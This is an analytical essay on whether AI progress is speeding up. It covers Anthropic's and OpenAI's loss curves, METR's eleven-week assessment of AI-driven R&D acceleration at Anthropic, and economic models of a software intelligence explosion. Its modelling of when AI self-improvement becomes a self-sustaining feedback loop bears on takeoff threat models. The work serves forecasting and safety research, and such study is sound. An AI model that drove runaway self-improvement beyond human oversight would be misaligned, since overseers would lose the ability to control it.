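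Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their levels. The most notable points on Anthropic's curve are three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model has a sharply lower loss and a much higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released. It also quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. If so, better methods probably explain more of their progress than larger training runs do. A backlog at OpenAI cannot explain a steep drop at Anthropic, which makes a cause common to both companies somewhat more likely, though one model is very weak evidence for a new slope.

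### One speed-up at each company

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 16.6 ECI points a year since reasoning models arrived, about twice the earlier rate. But different companies make up the frontier at different times, so the blogger nostalgebraist, in a late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), looked at them separately. OpenAI's progress sped up about twofold in 2024. Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025, and it looks roughly linear before and after that change.

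Many people attribute the second of these breaks to AI systems that help with AI research. The most prominent evidence for this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Nostalgebraist suggests that the break might instead be the same speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had a year earlier. If AI assistance had added to the gains from reinforcement learning, one might expect some company to have sped up twice, but neither company had done so on the ECI.

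The argument has some merit, but two breaks of the same size are weak evidence of a common cause, especially when each rests on a handful of models. The argument can also be tested. If reinforcement learning explains both breaks, the slope at Anthropic should now stay where it is. If AI assistance explains the second, the slope should keep rising, and OpenAI should show a second break of its own. The trend in OpenAI's loss has already broken again, though gw's backlog could account for that.

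It is just as hard to tell a jump from a steeper slope within one company. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart of Anthropic's capability scores in several ways. One version, with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and then a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits the points quite well. A forecaster who attributes the whole gain to a steeper slope will expect considerably more progress next year than one who attributes part of it to a jump.

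### Solved problems

Open problems in mathematics give a count of what AI models have achieved outside of tests. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which the LessWrong contributor djbinder published in December 2026, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. That rate is more than sixty times the earlier average.

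Neither the ECI nor the loss sped up by a factor of sixty. But a count of solved problems can jump while the underlying ability rises smoothly. Suppose AI ability rises by one unit a year and 100 famous problems are spread evenly between difficulties 10 and 12, because people have already solved nearly everything easier. While ability rises from 5 to 10, AI solves almost none of them. It then solves 50 in each of the next two years, after which none are left. A forecaster who extrapolated the count would first predict no solutions and later predict 50 a year indefinitely, and both forecasts would be wrong.

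The wave of results is very strong evidence that AI systems have passed an important level, but much weaker evidence that they are improving faster than before. New problems will replace the old ones, and the rate at which AI systems solve those would be more informative. The difficulty for forecasting is mapping the smooth series to the abrupt one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

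### How often technologies jump

Yudkowsky has argued since the 2000s that AI progress could be abrupt. His opponents have mostly appealed to base rates, meaning how often such jumps have happened in other technologies.

The research group AI Impacts made the largest collection of sudden jumps in technological trends, which Katja Grace summarised in 2020. The group examined 37 trends and measured each advance by how many years of earlier progress it equalled. Ten advances equalled more than a century, including the first nuclear weapons, the first ballistic missile able to cross the Atlantic, and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at a far higher temperature than those known a few years before. The group looked partly for cases where somebody suspected a jump, so ten out of 37 overstates how common such jumps are.

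By this measure, the breaks in AI trends are small. In February 2026 the time horizon was about a year ahead of its old trend, and by November OpenAI's loss was between four and five years ahead. The measure was designed for jumps, though, and is of little use for judging how often slopes change. A trend can change slope without a large initial jump and still end up just as far ahead of its old path.

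The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, thinks that innovation consists mostly of many small improvements. He infers that AI research depends no more on large advances than other fields do, because citations are spread among papers in much the same way in every academic field. Averages like this can't rule out a rare large advance. But if nostalgebraist is right, the breaks so far fit Hanson's view fairly well, since one improvement advanced OpenAI's models and then a competitor's about a year later.

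Paul Christiano made the best-known case for smooth progress in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that before anybody builds an AI that transforms the economy, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable, because many people are trying. He predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Progress that is smooth in this sense could still be very fast.

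Yudkowsky replies that a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect. His favourite example is the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Enrico Fermi's team added uranium and graphite layer by layer, which gradually raised k, the average number of further neutrons that each neutron led to. When k is below 1, a chain reaction started by one neutron dies out after producing an average of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, counting the first. When k is above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. Raising k from 0.999 to 1.001 therefore changes a reaction that dies out after about 1,000 neutrons into one that keeps growing.

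Christiano and Yudkowsky once bet on their disagreement. In late 2021, Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. By Bayes' rule, the result should at least double the odds one gives to Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's, which is a modest update. The evidence since then is no more decisive, because Yudkowsky can point to the solved problems and Christiano to the index scores of the same models.

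### Breaks that somebody could have forecast

A forecaster with only the old series could not have predicted any of these breaks. Other information might have helped, as the German budget would have helped someone forecasting prices in 1923.

People inside OpenAI knew that pretraining had stalled, that research had piled up and when the next large run would finish. Outsiders knew some of this, but they did not see the company's loss series until 22 November 2026, nine months after the break. How fast they learn from data did not affect this delay.

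Knowing the cause was less useful in the case of reinforcement learning. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) looked back at reasonable arguments that METR's time horizon might already have reached eight hours because of a large planned expansion of this kind of training. The expansion happened, but the best published figure at the time was a little over two hours, and progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. The arguments had identified the right cause but overestimated progress. Six months later, Cotra adjusted the trend modestly and underestimated progress.

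Breaks in other technologies also varied in whether theory predicted them. In 1940, five years before the first atomic bomb test, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would explode with the force of thousands of tons of dynamite. Extrapolating from the history of chemical explosives would have given no warning of this. The superconductor of 1987 surprised theorists as well as anyone extrapolating from past trends.

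Fermi's reactor is the most instructive case because his team forecast the break by extrapolation. They measured the neutrons after adding each layer. The count rose sharply as the pile grew, but its reciprocal, which is proportional to 1 − k, fell towards zero along a nearly straight line. By extending that line, they knew in advance which layer would make the pile critical. The corresponding quantity for AI would be how much each generation of models speeds up work on the next. METR tried to estimate this at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

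## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

The governments that ended the inflations announced their new rules, so people knew what the rules were even if they doubted the rules would last. AI companies make no such announcement when AI starts to do their research. Outsiders see any effect in the scores of later models. They then have to infer the cause, which is hard because extra compute, extra staff or a better training method would change the trend in scores in much the same way.

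METR has come closest to observing the cause directly, by sending its own people into Anthropic.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

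Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the most useful records included the date each model became available to most employees. A model can start to speed up research on that date, even if the company never releases it. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Anthropic could decline individual requests and redact anything that was not public. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. It then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists the main gaps as intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR saw the redacted evidence but writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

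### The estimate and its range

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

The evidence that outsiders can examine is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed the assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is almost no speedup, to 2.9. Brinsa notes that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

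The assumption matters so much because the best models now answer nearly every question correctly on many benchmarks. Under the simple formula for such an index, a model that improves from 95% to 98% on a benchmark gains as much ability as one that improves from 50% to 72%. Those three points may depend on a handful of questions whose difficulty the analyst has to assume.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the possibility that its scores jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept their old pace, as one could argue from the public models alone. The unreleased models' scores also helped raise the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9. But a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 may have made the later rise look steeper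 than it was. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the gap could mean either that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress, which it defines as twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In August the company told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same document and calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026),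 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has also crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the redacted report. The public evidence gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, so it can't show whether the speed-up has reached two.

### Reinforcement learning as a rival cause

If Anthropic's break was only OpenAI's reinforcement-learning speed-up arriving a year late, as nostalgebraist suspects, AI assistance may have had little to do with it. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because agents weren't good enough then, so a twofold break can happen without much help from AI. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, makes a similar point about the whole industry, where the index began to rise faster at least 18 months before AI tools could have helped researchers much.

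METR concedes part of this. It thinks much of the speed-up in late 2025 probably had other causes, and it credits AI only with most of the *current* acceleration. On this account, one cause started the acceleration and another took over within a year. That is possible, but the line of scores looks roughly straight after the break, so one effect would have had to fade about as fast as the other grew. Alternatively, the wide error bars could be hiding a change in slope between the two.

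There is good reason to expect the effect of reinforcement learning to fade, because companies began by spending a tiny share of their compute on it. Raising that share from 1% to 50% multiplies the compute used for reinforcement learning by 50, on top of any growth in total compute, but after that the share can only double. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted for this reason that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. If reinforcement learning were still the whole cause at Anthropic, its recent models should have begun to fall below the line. METR's chart shows no sign of that so far, which slightly favours METR's account.

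The slopes also count against the idea that Anthropic simply got the same speed-up as OpenAI, only later. dprkay puts the new slope on METR's chart at about 29 points a year, so the old one must have been about 15. That is close to the 16.6 points a year that the whole frontier has gained on Epoch AI's index since reasoning models arrived. If the two scales are comparable, Anthropic was already improving at nearly the faster pace before its own break. It had also released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, eight months before the break. The comparison is rough because the two indices may not use the same benchmarks. nostalgebraist could also answer that full-scale reinforcement learning came later than the first reasoning model.

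Some of METR's own evidence points the other way. The figure of 1.4 for all developers is roughly what one would expect if Anthropic had partly been catching up. One Anthropic researcher, whom METR identifies only as L, also favoured an interpretation involving a factor other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what that factor was.

Recent AI help has had little time to affect model scores. dprkay guesses that a better pretraining method takes three to six months to reach a finished model. Help from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, would then have started to affect scores around spring 2026, so only the few models released since then could show its effect.

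The acceleration could also be a one-off jump rather than a lasting change. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview was a larger model trained with more compute than the trend implied, in which case progress should slow again as compute returns to trend. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. dprkay finds METR's claim hard to reconcile with how much better Mythos Preview is than Claude Opus 4.7.

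### Dividing the credit

METR's subjective guess, which it calls substantially uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for its estimate. In the public part of the report, one researcher says that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

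Hiring is one competing cause. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one of them thought it was probably the biggest factor.

Compute for experiments may be a larger one. METR's statement about training compute does not cover it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

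If AI doubles what each researcher gets done, each unit of experiment compute becomes more valuable because there are more ideas to test. A company that can buy compute at a constant price will then double its compute too, and progress will double. The extra labour alone would have multiplied progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and the extra compute alone by 1.37. Labour therefore accounts for 55% of the increase in log progress, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. If compute becomes more expensive as the company buys more, it will buy less and AI's share will be higher.

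*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates the company's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. This total includes the cost of serving customers as well as running experiments. For compute to explain a change in the pace of progress, the growth rate of experiment compute would also have to change, but the estimated growth in spending is a steady fourfold per year.

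Tadepalli and METR are partly answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the extra compute nor the productivity gain, and METR's 80% could be right. But if chips run short next year, better AI researchers will produce 1.46 times the progress in this example instead of twice as much, and a forecaster who credited AI with all of the speedup will be too optimistic about the pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this finding.

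### Trials of developer speed

A randomised trial can separate the effect of AI from those of hiring, compute and other factors. METR ran one in early 2025, randomly assigning whether 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

When METR repeated the experiment in late 2025, developers no longer wanted to give up AI for half of their tasks. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has five tasks like that and five others that take two hours either way. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 20. If the developer keeps the first five out of the trial, the remaining tasks show no speedup. Trials of this kind will therefore understate the speedup more as AI becomes more useful.

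Even a perfect trial of this sort would measure how fast people write software, and most of those people would not be working on frontier models. A trial inside Anthropic would have to withhold the best model from a random half of its researchers, which the company has little reason to do.

### Surveys and counts of code

It is much easier to ask people how much AI helps them than to measure the effect. In one Anthropic document, heavy users reported a median speed-up of twofold and a mean of more than threefold. A forum poster, wunan, suspects these figures are inflated. Later staff estimates reached fourfold. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, where employees voted with emoji, the average was about twelvefold. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

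One reason for doubt is that developers in the early trial got even the direction of the effect wrong. METR (2026) had already reviewed an Anthropic staff survey in a February risk report and found that it gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were poorly framed. The meaning of the multiple is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict test of a 4x claim, under which Anthropic should be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes. The post considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful.

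A twelvefold gain for individuals can be consistent with a twofold gain for the company, because researchers' labour is only one input to progress. Cotra calculates that doubling overall progress may require labour to be about ten times as productive. The poll results fit that calculation, but the poll was loose, so they support it only weakly.

Code output can be counted without relying on anyone's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the code each engineer contributes was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, eight times the code still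 implies that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. The estimate depends heavily on how much code matters to output. If output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code doubles output, but if it rises with the sixth root, output increases by only 41%.

Anthropic also asks each new model to make the same kind of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025 and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is a real research task with an objective score, but it is about as well specified as research gets, and researchers still have to decide what to run with the faster code.

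### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time on the same hardware. The record fell from 45 minutes in 2024 to under three minutes by the end of 2025. Each record is published with the code that achieved it, so an outsider can see which improvements came from people and which from AI agents. METR classified the contributions this way in April 2026.

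That makes the speedrun one of the few places where anyone can trace a faster trend to its cause, one improvement at a time. But its experiments take minutes and cost very little, while researchers at a company like Anthropic may wait weeks for a large training run. AI that speeds up the speedrun a great deal could therefore speed up frontier research much less. The number of entrants also varies, so a burst of records may only mean that the contest has become more popular.

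Anthropic has offered to publish some of the missing measurements. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much of the company's AI research AI does and how the company allocates its compute. The share of work done by AI does not directly measure the speedup, because AI may do some work that people would otherwise have skipped. The compute figures could help settle Tadepalli's objection, but only if Anthropic also publishes them for the months before October 2025.

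## Growth models of automated AI research

Frisch and Peierls could forecast the power of an atomic bomb because they had a model of the chain reaction. Economists have tried to do something similar for automated AI research. They model how researchers, chips and earlier discoveries combine to produce new discoveries, then replace the researchers with AI systems. As with rational expectations, the forecast comes from what produces a trend, not from the trend itself. Such a model can predict a break before any sign of it appears in the data, but only if the model's structure and parameter values are right.

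### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson uses past regime changes as data, without having to model what caused them. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) describes world output since two million B.C. as three modes of growth: hunting, farming and industry. Within each mode, output doubles at a roughly steady interval, and each new mode has been far faster than the one before. In the industrial mode, output doubles about every 15 years.

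If the next transition resembles the last two, growth will speed up 60- to 250-fold. In a passage reprinted by Econlib (2008), Hanson put the new doubling time at between a week and a month, but speeding up a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he suggested machine intelligence at or above human level as the cause.

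Extrapolating the past century's growth would never predict such a break, whereas Hanson's method gives at least its rough size. But two past transitions are very little evidence. In June 1998, when he announced the work in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson expected the next doubling time to be between one month and four years. His range changed a great deal over the next ten years, though the history was the same. It is also unclear whether separate growth modes exist, because one continuous acceleration could have produced the same record, as Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out.

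Hanson suggested that growth slows as innovators use up the easy ideas and speeds up as a larger economy explores more ideas at once. The models of AI research quantify both effects.

### The feedback equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the basic form in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

growth rate of software = constant × (research effort)^λ × (software level)^−β

Software means algorithms, data, training methods and anything else besides compute that makes AI better. Doubling the software level halves the compute needed for the same result. The exponent λ (unrelated to the λ of the adaptive rule) measures how much faster progress gets when effort increases. It is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how much harder each further improvement becomes.

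While people do the research, effort grows as companies hire and buy chips. Software growth then settles at the rate where the extra effort just makes up for the increasing difficulty:

software growth = r × effort growth, where r = λ/β

r is the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles once. If effort stopped growing, software growth would fade. A straight line on a logarithmic chart of AI efficiency therefore depends on steady growth in the number of researchers and the compute they use.

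Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Effort is then proportional to software, and the equation becomes

growth rate of software = constant × (software level)^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, which means r above 1, and fades if r is below 1.

With λ = 1, an r of 1.25 gives β = 0.8, so each doubling of software raises the growth rate by about 15% (a factor of 2^0.2). An r of 0.8 gives β = 1.25, so each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 16% (a factor of 2^−0.25). The table shows how many times better software gets if the first doubling takes three months.

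| Months after full automation | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.6 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 9.5 | 16 | 38 |
| 18 | 21 | 64 | 1,800 |
| 24 | 40 | 256 | infinite by month 23 |

For the first six months, the three columns are too close to tell apart with real measurements, but after a year and a half they show very different outcomes.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, work through more extreme cases, starting from a doubling time of one month. At r = 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about 30-fold in just under a year. That is roughly as fast as AI improves today with growing compute, so even a feedback loop that slows down can produce a year of very fast progress. At r = 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the infinite series of doublings would finish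 in less than three months. Software can't double forever, so r must fall as it approaches physical limits. Eth and Davidson do not know how far those limits are above the first AI systems that can automate research.

*The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, objects to whole-economy models with this structure because an exponent slightly above 1 produces infinite output and one slightly below 1 does not. This is a good reason to distrust the later part of the curves, but it matters less for the first year, when software improves 14-fold at r = 0.95 and 19-fold at r = 1.05.

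The speed of progress is also weak evidence of which side of the threshold the system is on. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the counterpart of r is a reproduction number, much like k in Fermi's reactor. Feedback can pass the threshold before progress visibly accelerates, and better researchers or tools can speed up progress by raising the constant in the equation without strengthening the feedback.

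### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson saw that researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything, by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Epoch AI had done this for image recognition, where the compute needed for a given result halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch measured research effort by counting the people who published papers on computer vision and deep learning.

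| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Image recognition is the most relevant of these, because chess programs, linear programming and logic solvers did not use deep learning, and the figure for reinforcement learning measures how much data a system needs, not how much compute. Eth and Davidson also estimated r for algorithms in general, which typically improved 28% a year on large problems while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year. That gives an r of 4, and they suggest being especially skeptical of this estimate.

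They then raised the estimates to a range of about 1 to 4, because techniques applied after training and new abilities that efficiency figures leave out might each raise r by up to a factor of two. Compute had been growing throughout the period and may have caused part of the progress, so they cut the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed compute. The threshold of 1 is in the middle of that range, and the size of each adjustment was a judgement, so the data do not settle whether progress would speed up or slow down. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, likewise found that estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie on both sides of 1, with very imperfect measures of research input and output.

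Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, replaced the assumption that doubling software doubles the number of researchers. Better software can also make each AI researcher smarter, so they broke the loop into three links and multiplied them:

return to research × extra effort per capability point × capability points per unit of software > 1

They put the return to research, r in the simple equation, at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and experiment compute had each been growing about threefold a year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Multiplying training compute by 2.72 has added about 6.5 points to a model's score, and they assumed that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency adds as many. One unit of software in the formula is a 2.72-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

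The middle link is unknown. For the product to exceed 1, each extra ECI point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in the spring of 2026 would, if real, come to about 9% per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger. In a note with the same title, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

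### Compute bottlenecks

Research needs ideas and experiments, and experiments need compute. How much limited compute slows research depends on whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. The table compares two cases with fixed compute in which labour and experiments start out equally important. In the middle column, effort is the square root of the product of labour and compute. In the last column, researchers start out spending half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments, and better thinking does not shorten the wait.

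| Research labour multiplied by | Effort if thinking can partly replace experiments | Effort if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 2.0 |

If thinking cannot replace experiments, automating research at most doubles its pace, and the feedback loop stops. If thinking can partly replace experiments, the loop can still sustain itself, but doubling software raises research effort by only 41%, so r has to exceed 2 instead of 1.

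Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. This brings the threshold back down to 1 if useful experiments stay the same size, but not if they have to grow along with the best models. One piece of evidence that small experiments can be useful is that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

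Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether research labour and compute are substitutes or complements. They examined whether the companies shifted spending towards compute when it became cheaper relative to researchers. Labour and compute looked like substitutes when they counted all research compute, but like complements when they counted how many experiments at the scale of the largest models that compute could run. Four companies over ten years is probably too little data to decide between the two results.

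Training time also delays progress, because a discovery does not help with research until somebody trains a model that uses it. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs can fit within 20 months. Eth and Davidson therefore think that training would delay an explosion but not prevent it, as long as some of each efficiency gain is used to shorten training runs.

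### Weak links

A process with many steps can only go as fast as the steps that do not improve, and compute is one example of this problem. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models research as a set of tasks, some done by machines and some by people. In this model, a small improvement in machine intelligence speeds up progress in proportion to the machines' share of research spending. If machines take 20% of the budget, making them 10% better speeds up progress by about 2%.

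The share of tasks that AI can do matters much more. With moderately strong bottlenecks and a fixed budget, Jones's formula implies that even infinitely good AI can raise the pace by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − share of tasks automated)²

The limit on the speed-up is 4 if AI does half the tasks, 100 if it does 90% and 10,000 if it does 99%. With the strongest possible bottlenecks, the limits fall to the square roots of these numbers, which are 2, 10 and 100. Either way, most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. A forecaster who watched the share of automated tasks rise steadily from 30% to 60% would see modest speed-ups and could easily underestimate the effect of the next 30 points.

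*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the idea to the whole American economy. In their accounting, automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, whose productivity has grown at least five percentage points a year faster. They estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, American business would have had almost no productivity growth since then.

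When machines in the model also automate the search for ideas, simulated growth accelerates for at least 75 years and eventually reaches 5% a year or more. But output in 2040 is only 4% higher than it would have been if growth had stayed constant, and in 2060 only 19% higher. The tasks that people still do limit output, even when machines do most of the rest very well.

Jones and Tonetti modelled three scenarios for the distant future. In one, machines take over every task and income becomes infinite in finite time. In another, people keep a few tasks forever, and growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people improve. The third lies between the two. The three paths look almost the same for 75 years, so what happens to the last few tasks hardly affects the forecast for this century.

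That conclusion depends on how fast automation proceeds. Jones and Tonetti estimated its past speed by asking ChatGPT what fraction of tasks machines did at various dates. They call this the weakest link in their results and warn that the numbers will change. The estimate also reflects seven decades of automation by technologies such as combine harvesters, welding robots and payroll software. If AI can learn new tasks much faster than engineers could build a machine for each one, the automation the model predicts will be far too slow.

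AI research could advance quickly even if the economy changes slowly, because research has fewer physical steps. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that the economy needs. The narrow abilities alone could drive an acceleration. It would appear in tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, and might do little for output elsewhere.

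Weak links could also make an acceleration in AI research short-lived. Suppose a training run has two stages that cost the same, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45%, and no amount of progress on it can cut the total by more than half. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones. Output jumps when the robot arrives, then falls back once the low apples are gone.

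Bottleneck arguments have a mixed record over short periods. In 2025, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argued that messy data, expensive compute and growing complexity would prevent an obvious acceleration for several years. A year later, METR measured a doubling of the pace at Anthropic. The bottlenecks may well exist, but they did not prevent this first speed-up.

### What a doubling implies

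If AI caused the doubling, it must have made Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works backwards to estimate how much faster.

Cotra reasons that capability depends on both software and training compute, and training compute did not start growing faster, so software must account for the whole acceleration. If the two used to contribute equally to progress, as Forethought assumes in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed, because half of three plus half of one is two. If software used to contribute two thirds, it has to improve only 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the software speedup.

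Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, multiplying progress by two to three takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the increase in progress. Anthropic has also been using up easy ideas faster than before, which makes further progress harder, so Cotra raises her figure for labour to about ten. She means that researchers work as if they had ten days for each day that passes outside, which is worth much more than having ten times as many colleagues.

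Each step depends on an assumption that is hard to check. If Anthropic also had twice the experiment compute its old trend implied, the range falls from 4–9 to 2–4.5.

Cotra's point about easy ideas also implies that AI's contribution must keep rising steeply just to sustain a faster pace of software progress. If r is 1, software that improves 2.5 times as fast needs research effort that grows 2.5 times as fast. Effort that used to triple every year would have to grow almost sixteenfold each year, and hiring cannot supply that. If AI's contribution levels off, progress will slow down again.

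Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks what the doubling implies about the strength of the loop, which is a separate question from how soon AI will automate research fully. He also divides the loop into three links, though at different points from Cunningham and colleagues, and revises his view of each:

- Higher capability leads to more research labour. This link is much stronger than he thought, because a very large gain in labour came with only about two years' worth of ECI progress.
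- More labour leads to more total research effort. He revises this only slightly. The doubling counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without faster growth in compute, but not against the view that compute will limit the speed-up at several times today's pace.
- More effort leads to higher capability. This link is a little stronger, because part of the acceleration in late 2025 probably came from progress getting easier and not from extra effort.

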